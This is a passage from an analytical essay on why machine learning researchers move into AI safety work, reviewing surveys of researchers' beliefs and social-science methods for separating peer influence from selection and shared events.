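Deferring to a community also requires knowing what its members believe. In spring 2024, the company AE Studio tested whether alignment researchers know this by surveying about 125 of them, nearly all recruited through LessWrong. Respondents rated statements about the field, then predicted how the community as a whole would rate them (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

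Respondents wrongly predicted the community's views on some important questions. Most did not expect human-level AI within five years but thought that the community did. They predicted that the community would see capabilities work and alignment work as incompatible, when it clearly leaned towards seeing them as compatible. They also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much their colleagues valued high intelligence over qualities such as a strong work ethic. But they were very accurate about which research directions their colleagues found promising.

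The difference may arise because research directions are visible in papers and job advertisements, whereas the people who post most about timelines are probably the ones who expect AI soonest. Respondents may also have been thinking of a different community from the one that answered a survey on LessWrong. In either case, a newcomer who adopted "the community's" timelines in 2024 could easily have adopted a view that most of its members did not hold. A capabilities researcher may likewise overestimate how much disapproval they would meet from safety researchers.

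Experts disagree more than outsiders might think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 of them. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected.

### Knowing the ideas and worrying about them

If researchers become concerned by learning the arguments, those who know more about AI safety should be more worried. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) found that they are, though the link is weak. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. All had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year, so they are much more like the people who might move into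 AI safety than the forum users in Clarke's survey are.

Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, before and after a short reading. The earlier figure, that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, comes from Field's abstract. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

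People who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

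Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, not from disagreement with it. If so, teaching researchers why a capable system might resist being switched off, for example, would make them more worried and perhaps lead more of them to move into AI safety.

The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. When Hyvärinen asked friends what they had read before they were convinced, the most common answer was that they had always thought the subject important and had started reading for that reason. The roughly ten safety researchers in Field's sample probably strengthen the correlation too, since they know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their job. The most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could use Field's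 method to argue that people worry because they don't understand the technology. A correlation alone doesn't justify either inference.

The readings are a more direct test, because Field assigned them at random. One was by Russell, one was Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, and one was Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario of the near future. The fourth, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk, was the baseline. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and all four had similar effects.

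This counts somewhat against the idea that exposure to an argument is enough. But only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each, and none of them read for more than a few minutes. Hyvärinen read two books, took a course and remained unconvinced, while about half of the researchers Gates followed up said a single conversation had some lasting effect on their beliefs. Learning about the arguments probably raises concern in some people. To find out how many, someone would have to offer a full course to randomly chosen machine learning researchers and survey them and a control group a year later.

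### Telling reasoning from deference

A researcher can check how much of a conclusion is their own by trying to state the strongest objection to it. Nanda recommends spending an hour writing out the case for AI safety, then every counter-argument one can think of. A stricter version is to put the objection to someone who believes it and ask what is missing. People who have only taken a conclusion from others tend to know the weak objections that its supporters like to answer. But Hyvärinen could discuss both sides fluently without holding either view, so this test detects ignorance of the arguments more reliably than deference to other people.

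It is harder to imitate others when naming the evidence that would reverse the choice. Nanda asks researchers for their cruxes, the beliefs that, if changed, would change what they work on. Someone who would leave interpretability if its tools still missed deliberately planted flaws in three years has a reason of their own. If a researcher would leave because their mentor left, they are deferring. Writing the condition down with a date helps, because it is easy to forget once it has been met.

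A view is more likely to rest on reasons if a person keeps it when the people around them change. Aaronson stayed interested in alignment after the people who had recruited him to OpenAI left. edwardf8's opinion of the AI companies shifted over one weekend among safety researchers, but his opinion after a year back at Carnegie Mellon would be more informative. People may also change their minds because new colleagues offer better arguments, and keeping a view is weak evidence of reasoning when the new colleagues already share it.

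The same tests apply to researchers who stay in capabilities work. Someone who thinks the risks are overblown because everyone in the laboratory does is deferring just as much as a student who takes them seriously because everyone at a safety retreat does. A person can also pass the tests without moving into safety work. Bengio understood Russell's argument for years before he acted on it.

### When deferring is reasonable

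Nanda nearly gave up on AI safety because he worried that he needed settled views of his own. He now tries hard to form them, but still largely defers to others on big decisions because he expects that to be more accurate. He thinks it isn't hard to find people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer. He points out that doctoral students take years to form an independent view of one narrow topic, and that whether AI threatens human existence is a harder question than most theses address. He wants his own views mainly because they motivate him and help him make the many small decisions in research.

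It is hard to choose whom to trust. Nanda's test is whether a person would find out if they were wrong. Mathematicians usually would, because a faulty proof fails, while moral philosophers get much less feedback. By that standard, a safety researcher is a good guide to whether a method works on current models, but a poorer guide to the chance of extinction this century. Nanda also notes that most of the world thinks AI safety is nonsense, and that a person inclined to defer should take this view seriously too.

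How much checking is worthwhile depends on the decision. A researcher can reasonably take a friend's word that the subject deserves ten hours of reading, since little is lost if the friend is wrong. Giving up an established research programme calls for more checking. Nanda thinks an engineer or research assistant can do excellent work while relying on the judgment of someone they trust. A professor who switches, however, will also be choosing problems for students.

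Other people are also more likely to copy the professor. In the cascade model, when Tom follows his own evidence, the benefit goes to the people behind him in line. Senior researchers therefore have more reason than newcomers to check the arguments, or at least to admit when they haven't. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* offers wording for admitting this, including "I honestly don't know who to defer to". A colleague who hears that knows not to count the speaker's timeline as another independent forecast.

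## Separating social influence from selection and shared events

Selection can look like social influence. If researchers who already worry about AI are more likely to befriend safety researchers, moves into safety will be more common among those with safety contacts even if the contacts have no effect.

### A gap that contacts did not cause

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 machine learning researchers, 200 are predisposed to safety work, perhaps because they have always found the arguments about AI risk plausible. These 200 switch to safety work at a rate of 20% a year, and the other 800 at 1%. Of the predisposed, 60% have a safety contact, compared with 10% of the others, but nobody influences anyone else's decision to switch.

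| Group | Researchers | Switch within a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predisposed, with a contact | 120 | 24 |
| Predisposed, without a contact | 80 | 16 |
| Others, with a contact | 80 | 0.8 |
| Others, without a contact | 720 | 7.2 |

Of the 200 people with a contact, 24.8 switch (12.4%), compared with 23.2 of the 800 without one (2.9%). Contacts cause none of these switches, but someone who knew only who had a contact and who switched would conclude that contacts more than quadruple the rate and account for about 19 of the 25 switches among people who had one.

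An analyst who could tell who was predisposed would find that, within each group, people with and without a contact switch at the same rate, but predisposition is hard to measure. Suppose a questionnaire classified 80% of each group correctly. Among the people it labeled predisposed, 17.3% of those with a contact would switch, compared with 6.8% of those without. Among everyone else, the figures would be 6.2% and 1.5%. Adjusting for the questionnaire's answers would reduce the overall gap from 9.5 percentage points to about 6.5, so even a fairly good measure would remove only about a third of the spurious gap.

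The gap could also include some real influence. If having a contact raised everyone's rate by 2 points, the gap would be 11.5 points, nearly six times the true effect.

A shared event makes the pattern look even more like influence. Suppose an alarming incident, such as the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, doubles the rate among the predisposed to 40% and doesn't change the rate among the others. The rate for people with a contact rises from 12.4% to 24.4%, and for people without one from 2.9% to 4.9%. Everyone read the same news, but an observer would see a burst of switching after the incident, mostly among people who knew safety researchers, and might think the contacts had spread the alarm. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* points out that people with ties also tend to share surroundings. Colleagues in one laboratory, for example, use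 the same unreleased models and hear about the same internal incidents.

### The reflection problem

Comparing teams can show that people switch more often when more of their teammates have switched, but it often can't show whether the teammates influenced them. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) explains why and calls this the reflection problem. Someone who didn't know how mirrors work could not tell, from watching a person and their reflection move together, which one moved the other. A team's average behaviour poses a similar problem because it includes the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

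In a simple version of the model, a researcher's chance of switching, $y$, depends on their own prior concern about AI, $z$, and on the share of the team that switches, $\bar{y}$:

$$y = \beta\bar{y} + \gamma z$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of influence and $\gamma$ the strength of the researcher's own concern. Averaging over the team, whose mean concern is $\bar{z}$, gives

$$\bar{y} = \frac{\gamma\bar{z}}{1-\beta}$$

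Suppose one team has an average concern of 2 and 10% of its members switch, while another has an average concern of 4 and 20% switch. These figures fit exactly if there is no influence and each point of concern adds 5 percentage points to a member's chance of switching. They also fit exactly if each point adds only 2.5 percentage points and influence adds half of the team's switching rate ($\beta = 0.5$).

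Data on individuals can help distinguish the two explanations. A member of the first team whose own concern is 3 has a 15% chance of switching under the first explanation and a 12.5% chance under the second. But this works only if concern varies within teams and average concern differs between them. If the averages were the same, every team would have the same rate of switching. Manski found that in such models influence can be estimated only when the traits that define the groups and the traits that affect behaviour are "moderately" related.

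A third explanation fits the individual data as well as the second. Each point of a researcher's own concern adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of switching, and each point of the team's average concern adds another 2.5, whether or not any teammate switches. The member with a concern of 3 again has a 12.5% chance. Manski calls an effect of other people's behaviour endogenous and an effect of their characteristics exogenous. The difference matters to a funder who pays one member of a team to switch. An endogenous effect would make the teammates more likely to switch too, and their moves would encourage still more, whereas with only an exogenous effect the payment would move just the person who received it.

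The analyst also has to know which people influence a researcher. They might be the researcher's team, people they did their doctorate with, or strangers they follow online. Manski showed that analysts can't tell from records of behaviour alone which group matters, or whether any does. He thought this was why economists who doubted social effects and sociologists who assumed them could disagree for so long.

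### What friendships and dates can't settle

Shalizi and Thomas proved that following individual friendships over time isn't enough to isolate influence either, although it should work better than comparing teams because an influence has to come before its effect. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, or the two may be friends because they both like thrills. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying. Stopping Joey would help stop Ian only if Ian jumped because of Joey's example.

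The proof is easier to follow if Ian and Joey are machine learning researchers and Joey switches to safety first. Joey's switch suggests that he has some hidden trait, such as a tendency to take speculative risks seriously. His friendship with Ian suggests that Ian has the trait too, because people with the trait tend to become friends. The trait makes Ian more likely to switch the next year, so Joey's switch predicts Ian's even if Joey had no effect on him.

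To separate influence from selection, the analyst has to measure the part of the trait that affects friendships or the part that affects switching, or make strong assumptions about how the process works. Collecting the same data on more people doesn't help, because the records can be identical with or without influence. Adjusting for what Ian was doing the year before doesn't help either.

Shalizi and Thomas also tested a popular shortcut, which uses friendships that only one person acknowledges. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas the effect of similarity should be equal in both directions. In 5,000 simulations of a 400-person network with a hidden trait and no influence, the difference between the two directions should have been positive about half the time, but it was positive about 77% of the time. This imbalance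 arose partly because people preferred to name friends with middling values of the trait. A similar imbalance is likely in AI safety, where many people would name Bengio or Hinton as an influence and few would be named in return.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and attribute the effects of copying to a shared trait. In another of their simulations, people copied their neighbours' choices at random, and neighbours tended to share a social trait that had no effect on anyone's choice. After a while the trait predicted the choice anyway, and during one run the direction of the association reversed. If researchers picked topics by copying their friends, and effective altruists were mostly friends with one another, being an effective altruist would predict safety work even if the movement's ideas had persuaded nobody. Analysts using a survey that didn't record friendships could then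 mistake copying for conviction.

Shalizi and Thomas mention a partial remedy, which is to compare a researcher's friend with someone who is just as similar to the researcher but could not have influenced him. For example, Ian might have been equally close at university to Joey and to a classmate he has not spoken to since. If the classmate's later move into AI safety predicts Ian's as well as Joey's does, similarity is probably the explanation. If Joey's predicts it better, the difference is a rough estimate of influence, provided that Ian resembles both men equally. This may not hold if Ian stayed in touch with Joey because they had more in common.

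### How far simple methods overstated influence

The error can be large. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, studied 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. For about five months they recorded who started using Yahoo! Go, a mobile service launched in July 2007. The service seemed to spread from friend to friend. The share of adopters was five times as high among an adopter's contacts as among a non-adopter's. Friends were also 100–500% more likely to adopt within two days of each other than if the adoption dates had been shuffled.

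Aral and colleagues then estimated the influence of friends by comparing users who had a friend on Yahoo! Go with users picked at random. They also compared them with matched users, who had been equally likely to have such a friend but didn't have one. They calculated this likelihood from 46 characteristics, including location, phones, messaging and reading habits. In the first two-week period, people with at least one friend on Yahoo! Go were 9 times as likely to adopt it as the randomly chosen users, but only about 3 times as likely as the matched ones. For people with four or more such friends, the estimate from the random comparison was 7 times the estimate from the matched one. Overall, Aral and colleagues calculated that the random comparison overestimated influence by 300–700%.

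They calculated that influence could explain at most 49.8% of adoptions by people who had an adopter friend. The true share may be much lower, because friends may have seen the same advertisements or shared tastes that Yahoo had no record of. Shalizi and Thomas point out that matching people on observed characteristics doesn't remove the effects of hidden similarities, which then get counted as contagion.

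The simple method was most misleading soon after the launch, because early adopters were unusually similar to one another. It also made each additional adopter friend appear to have a larger effect than the last, whereas after matching the effect was constant or diminishing. The apparent increase arose because people with many adopter friends belonged to groups whose members were more alike. Both errors seem likely in the history of AI safety, because its early researchers came largely from a few small circles. Similarity alone might make a cluster of early switchers look like a group that had passed a tipping point.

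The percentages don't apply to career changes. Trying a mobile service takes minutes, and friends may matter much more, or much less, when someone is deciding what to do for the next ten years. A study of career changes would also have worse data, because Yahoo had daily records of what its users read, while an analyst of machine learning careers would usually have only publications, employers and degrees.

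### Life scientists who went into business

The closest parallels in science come from university biologists who started working with companies. In the 1970s many of their colleagues thought profiting from research was improper, much as many academics later considered research on existential risk from AI fringe. *When Do Scientists Become Entrepreneurs?* (Stuart and Ding, 2006) examined whether scientists were more likely to make this move when people around them already had.

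They found 917 academic scientists who had founded a biotechnology company (190) or joined the scientific advisory board of a new one (727), and compared them with 5,120 randomly chosen academics with the same mix of disciplines and doctoral years. They then estimated how each factor changed the rate at which scientists made the move, controlling for the scientist's publications, patents and job changes, the prestige of their universities, the calendar year, and whether the university had an office for commercialising research. They also measured how commercial a scientist's research was, by counting co-authors in industry and by comparing the words in the scientist's titles with those in papers by people who had already gone into business. Without this measure, colleagues might have appeared to influence one another's moves into business when they moved because their research had commercial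 value.

Each co-author who had already gone into business multiplied a scientist's rate of doing so by about 1.6. Each colleague at the same university who had done so had a smaller effect. Having ten such colleagues instead of none multiplied the rate by 1.2 before 1990 and by only 1.07 afterwards. Each one raised the rate by about 6% in science departments, but by about 0.5% in medical schools, where commercial work had long been more acceptable. Prestigious colleagues had more effect than others.

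Stuart and Ding had predicted this pattern because they assumed that colleagues' examples made a frowned-upon activity seem acceptable. Once everyone accepts the activity, one more example should change little. If safety work is similar, a colleague's switch affected approval ($A$ in the rule from the first section) more when most academics disapproved of such work than it does now.

They used dates to check whether scientists had sought out commercial colleagues on purpose:

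- **Jobs.** The biotechnology industry barely existed before 1976, so few scientists could have chosen a university then for its links with business. Stuart and Ding repeated the analysis with people who already had their doctorates by then and never changed employer. This left 292 of the 917 moves, and colleagues still had an effect.
- **Co-authors.** A scientist planning to start a company might look for a co-author who already has one. But co-authors whom a scientist had worked with before they went into business were associated with a threefold increase in the rate, compared with about 1.5 times for those the scientist met afterwards.

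Both checks make it less likely that the result comes from people looking for business contacts, but neither rules out homophily on some older trait. For example, two biologists who wrote papers together in 1970 may both have been impatient with academic life, and one may have left for business in 1980 and the other in 1985 for that reason.

Even if the effect is real, persuasion may not be the cause. Stuart and Ding admit that they often can't separate a change of attitude from better access to investors and introductions. Access seems to have mattered a good deal, since the best-connected co-author was an especially strong predictor. The scientist's rate rose by a factor of about 1.6 for each company that co-author was involved with. Among scientists who never changed employer, the number of commercial co-authors no longer mattered once the analysis included how well connected the best-connected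 one was.

The sample includes only companies that filed to sell shares to the public, so it leaves out most failures. It also groups founders with advisors. Stuart and Ding found that similar factors predicted founding and advising, but Ding and Choi, in *Divergent Paths or Stepping Stones*, later found that founders and advisors had different profiles and that founding tended to come earlier in a career. A professor who advises a company usually remains a professor, so most of the 917 moves were more like joining a safety project part-time than switching to safety work.

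Some discoveries may also be easier to sell than others in ways that words in titles don't capture. To address this, Marx, of Boston University, used about 20,000 "twin" articles to compare teams that had made essentially the same advance. Several factors identified in earlier studies no longer seemed to matter, but teams whose former collaborators included star serial entrepreneurs were still much more likely to start a company. The influence of well-connected collaborators is therefore the best supported of these results, though introductions could explain it just as well as the example these collaborators set.

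### Department heads and peers in medical schools

Bercovitz and Feldman's *Academic Entrepreneurs* (2008) followed 1,780 faculty members to see who reported inventions to their university, which takes less commitment than founding a company. The faculty came from the medical schools of Duke and Johns Hopkins, according to SSTI, a non-profit that covers innovation policy. The study accounted for people's departments and backgrounds, including where and how long ago they had trained.

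Faculty were more likely to report inventions when the head of their department did, though sometimes only symbolically. They were also more likely to report inventions, and to do so sincerely, when they saw peers in a similar position doing it. People who had trained at universities active in commercialising research took part more, and those who had finished training longer ago took part less. When the norms someone had learned in training conflicted with those of their present department, they usually followed the department's.

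A junior researcher can please a head of laboratory who cares about safety through symbolic participation, such as adding a paragraph on risks to a capabilities paper or writing only one safety paper. An analyst who counted any safety publication as a switch would therefore overestimate the head's influence. Peers have less power to reward such gestures, so following peers into safety work is somewhat better evidence of a real change.

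Selection remains a problem because faculty choose their departments and heads help choose faculty. A department may also have an inventive head and inventive members because its subject produces many inventions. Both medical schools were also encouraging staff to report inventions, whereas few machine learning departments press their members to work on safety.

The studies disagree somewhat about the effect of training. Stuart and Ding found that the number of entrepreneurs at a scientist's doctoral university had no significant effect after controlling for later circumstances. Liu and colleagues found that postdocs adopted their advisors' attitudes to patenting. Both findings could be right, since a student may learn much more from an advisor than from the university's other professors.

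### Who writes papers with whom in AI safety

Nobody has done a study like Stuart and Ding's for AI safety. The closest is Roytburg and Miller's map of co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject, by 20,690 authors. They then kept the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers.

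Of the collaborations between these authors, 83.1% stayed within one field. Ethics researchers had 68.2% of their collaborations inside their own group, slightly less than the 73.5% reported earlier for safety researchers. A chain of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was 21.5%, so the two groups are further apart than they would be by chance.

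They also stress how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% after they shuffled the labels. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which would happen even in a network with no divide.

Like the 73.5%, the 83.1% describes who works together but doesn't show who influenced whom. Each author has a single label based on all their papers from 2020 to 2025, so the map can't show whether an author's work changed during that period.

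People who switch fields are especially hard to see in Roytburg and Miller's map. Someone with 30 papers on robotics and two on safety would count as a pure safety researcher, because the map leaves out the robotics papers. Someone who had just published a first safety paper would not be in the author network. These choices made sense because Roytburg and Miller wanted to measure the distance between two established fields, not movement into either.

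An analyst could use the full set of 102,329 papers to test whether researchers switched to safety more often after a past co-author did. The test should use earlier collaborations on other subjects, like Aaronson's paper on quantum money with Paul Christiano. If someone's first safety paper has a safety researcher as co-author, that paper is both the tie and the outcome, so it can't show that one led to the other. Following Stuart and Ding, the analyst should count only collaborations that began before the co-author switched. The result would still include any homophily that had brought the two together.

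### Randomised invitations

Manski lists three sources of evidence on social effects: experiments that assign people to groups at random, people's own explanations, and records of what they did. Almost everything known about switching to AI safety comes from people's own explanations. To get better evidence, an organisation could start by randomly choosing which machine learning researchers to invite to meet safety researchers.

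The analysis should compare everyone invited, including people who ignored the invitation, with everyone not invited. Comparing attendees with everyone else would reintroduce selection, since people who accept are likely to be more interested in safety already. The outcome would be whether safety was the main part of a person's job three years later, as judged by someone who didn't know who had been invited.

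Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 researchers to a two-day workshop and 100 come. Three years later, 4% of those invited have switched, compared with 3% of another 1,000 who were not invited. The invitations led to 10 extra switches. If they affected only the people who attended, the workshop raised attendees' chance of switching by 10 percentage points, which would be a very large effect.

Yet a difference of 10 people in 1,000 could easily arise by chance, so the organisers could not be confident that the effect was real. They would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance, or about 20,000 if only 50 in every 1,000 came. Low attendance is therefore the main threat to this design, and the response rates to cold emails from Gates and Arkose suggest it would be serious. The organisers could do better by inviting people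 through someone they know, or by also measuring a more common outcome, such as a first safety paper.

Guests would probably also talk to colleagues who had not been invited. This would spread the effect to the comparison group and make the workshop look less useful than it was. Inviting whole laboratories at random would reduce the problem but require even more people.

### Applicants near a cut-off

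Fellowships that already score their applicants allow another test, which compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it. If the cut-off is 3, an applicant who scores 3.01 gets a place and one who scores 2.99 does not, though the two hardly differ. The outcome is again whether they are working mainly on safety some years later. To study established researchers, the analyst would have to separate applicants who had a career in another part of machine learning from students.

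The main threat to the comparison is that rejected applicants may get mentoring anyway, by applying again, as many do at MATS, or by joining a different fellowship. The comparison would then show the effect of getting a place this year instead of later or elsewhere, which could be close to zero even if mentoring made a large difference. The analyst should therefore record what rejected applicants did afterwards.

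Small numbers also make the comparison imprecise. If there were 40 people on each side of the cut-off, and 60% of those above it and 45% of those below it later worked in safety, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 22 points. Combining several years of applications would help, provided the scoring had stayed much the same. The comparison also requires a cut-off that decides who gets a place. At MATS, the cut-off only decides whose applications the mentors see, and they reject most of those applicants, so crossing it changes a borderline applicant's prospects very little. If staff move favourites over the cut-off, the people on either side of it are no longer alike.

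This design measures the combined effect of everything a fellowship provides, including the stipend and the line on a résumé. A programme could isolate the effect of personal contact by randomly giving some fellows more time with their mentors.

### Chance assignment to teams and offices

Companies sometimes put people together for reasons unrelated to their interests. A laboratory might seat new capabilities researchers wherever a desk is free, so some sit beside the safety team and others sit two floors away. An analyst could then compare how many in each group transfer to safety within two years. Aral and colleagues mention studies of randomly assigned roommates at Dartmouth College as a model, but note that such assignments are rare.

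The main threat is that the assignment wasn't random. A manager may have put someone beside the safety team because that person had asked about its work. The analyst should check whether people placed near the team and people placed elsewhere were similar when they arrived, for example in how many had already cited safety papers. Anthropic's reassignment of more than 100 employees in November 2026 would not count as random, because the company presumably chose people whose skills suited the projects.

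Chance assignment also makes the reflection problem easier to handle, as long as the analyst classifies neighbours by what they worked on before the newcomer arrived. A desk neighbour who was already working on safety can't have taken it up because of the newcomer. If the analyst instead counted neighbours who switched during the same two years, a neighbour and the newcomer might have influenced each other, or both might have reacted to the same unreleased model.

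It is hard to test for social influence by finding researchers who were pushed into safety by an event such as the closure of their old team, then seeing whether their friends followed. Aral and colleagues warn that such shocks are seldom independent of the friendship. Two friends often work on similar problems, so whatever closed one's team may also have made the other's work less attractive.

### Before and after an advisor's turn

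The earlier section on advisors compared papers by students who had joined their advisor before the advisor turned to safety with papers by students whose advisors had not moved. It would be better to compare what the students work on three years after graduating, when their advisors no longer pay them.

Students who graduated shortly before their advisor turned to safety provide a second comparison. They chose the same advisor for much the same reasons, but left before the advisor's new interest could affect their thesis. If 8% of them later worked on safety, compared with 20% of the students who still had two years left, part of that 12-point difference would be due to safety becoming more popular with each year of graduates. If the share among other advisors' students rose from 7% to 11% between the same two cohorts, that trend would account for 4 points and the advisor's turn for roughly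 the remaining 8.

The main threat is that whatever moved the advisor into safety also moved the students directly. ChatGPT probably shocked a group building language models more than one working on medical images, so the comparison groups should work on similar subjects. The analyst should also check the years before the advisor's move. If the students' interest in safety was already rising faster than elsewhere, they may have influenced the advisor.

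An analyst who dated Bengio's turn to AI safety from the launch of LawZero in 2025, not from his change of mind in early 2023, would count two years of his possible influence as part of the "before" period and so underestimate that influence. It would be best to set a dating rule in advance, such as using the date of an advisor's first public statement about the risks, and apply it to every advisor in the study.
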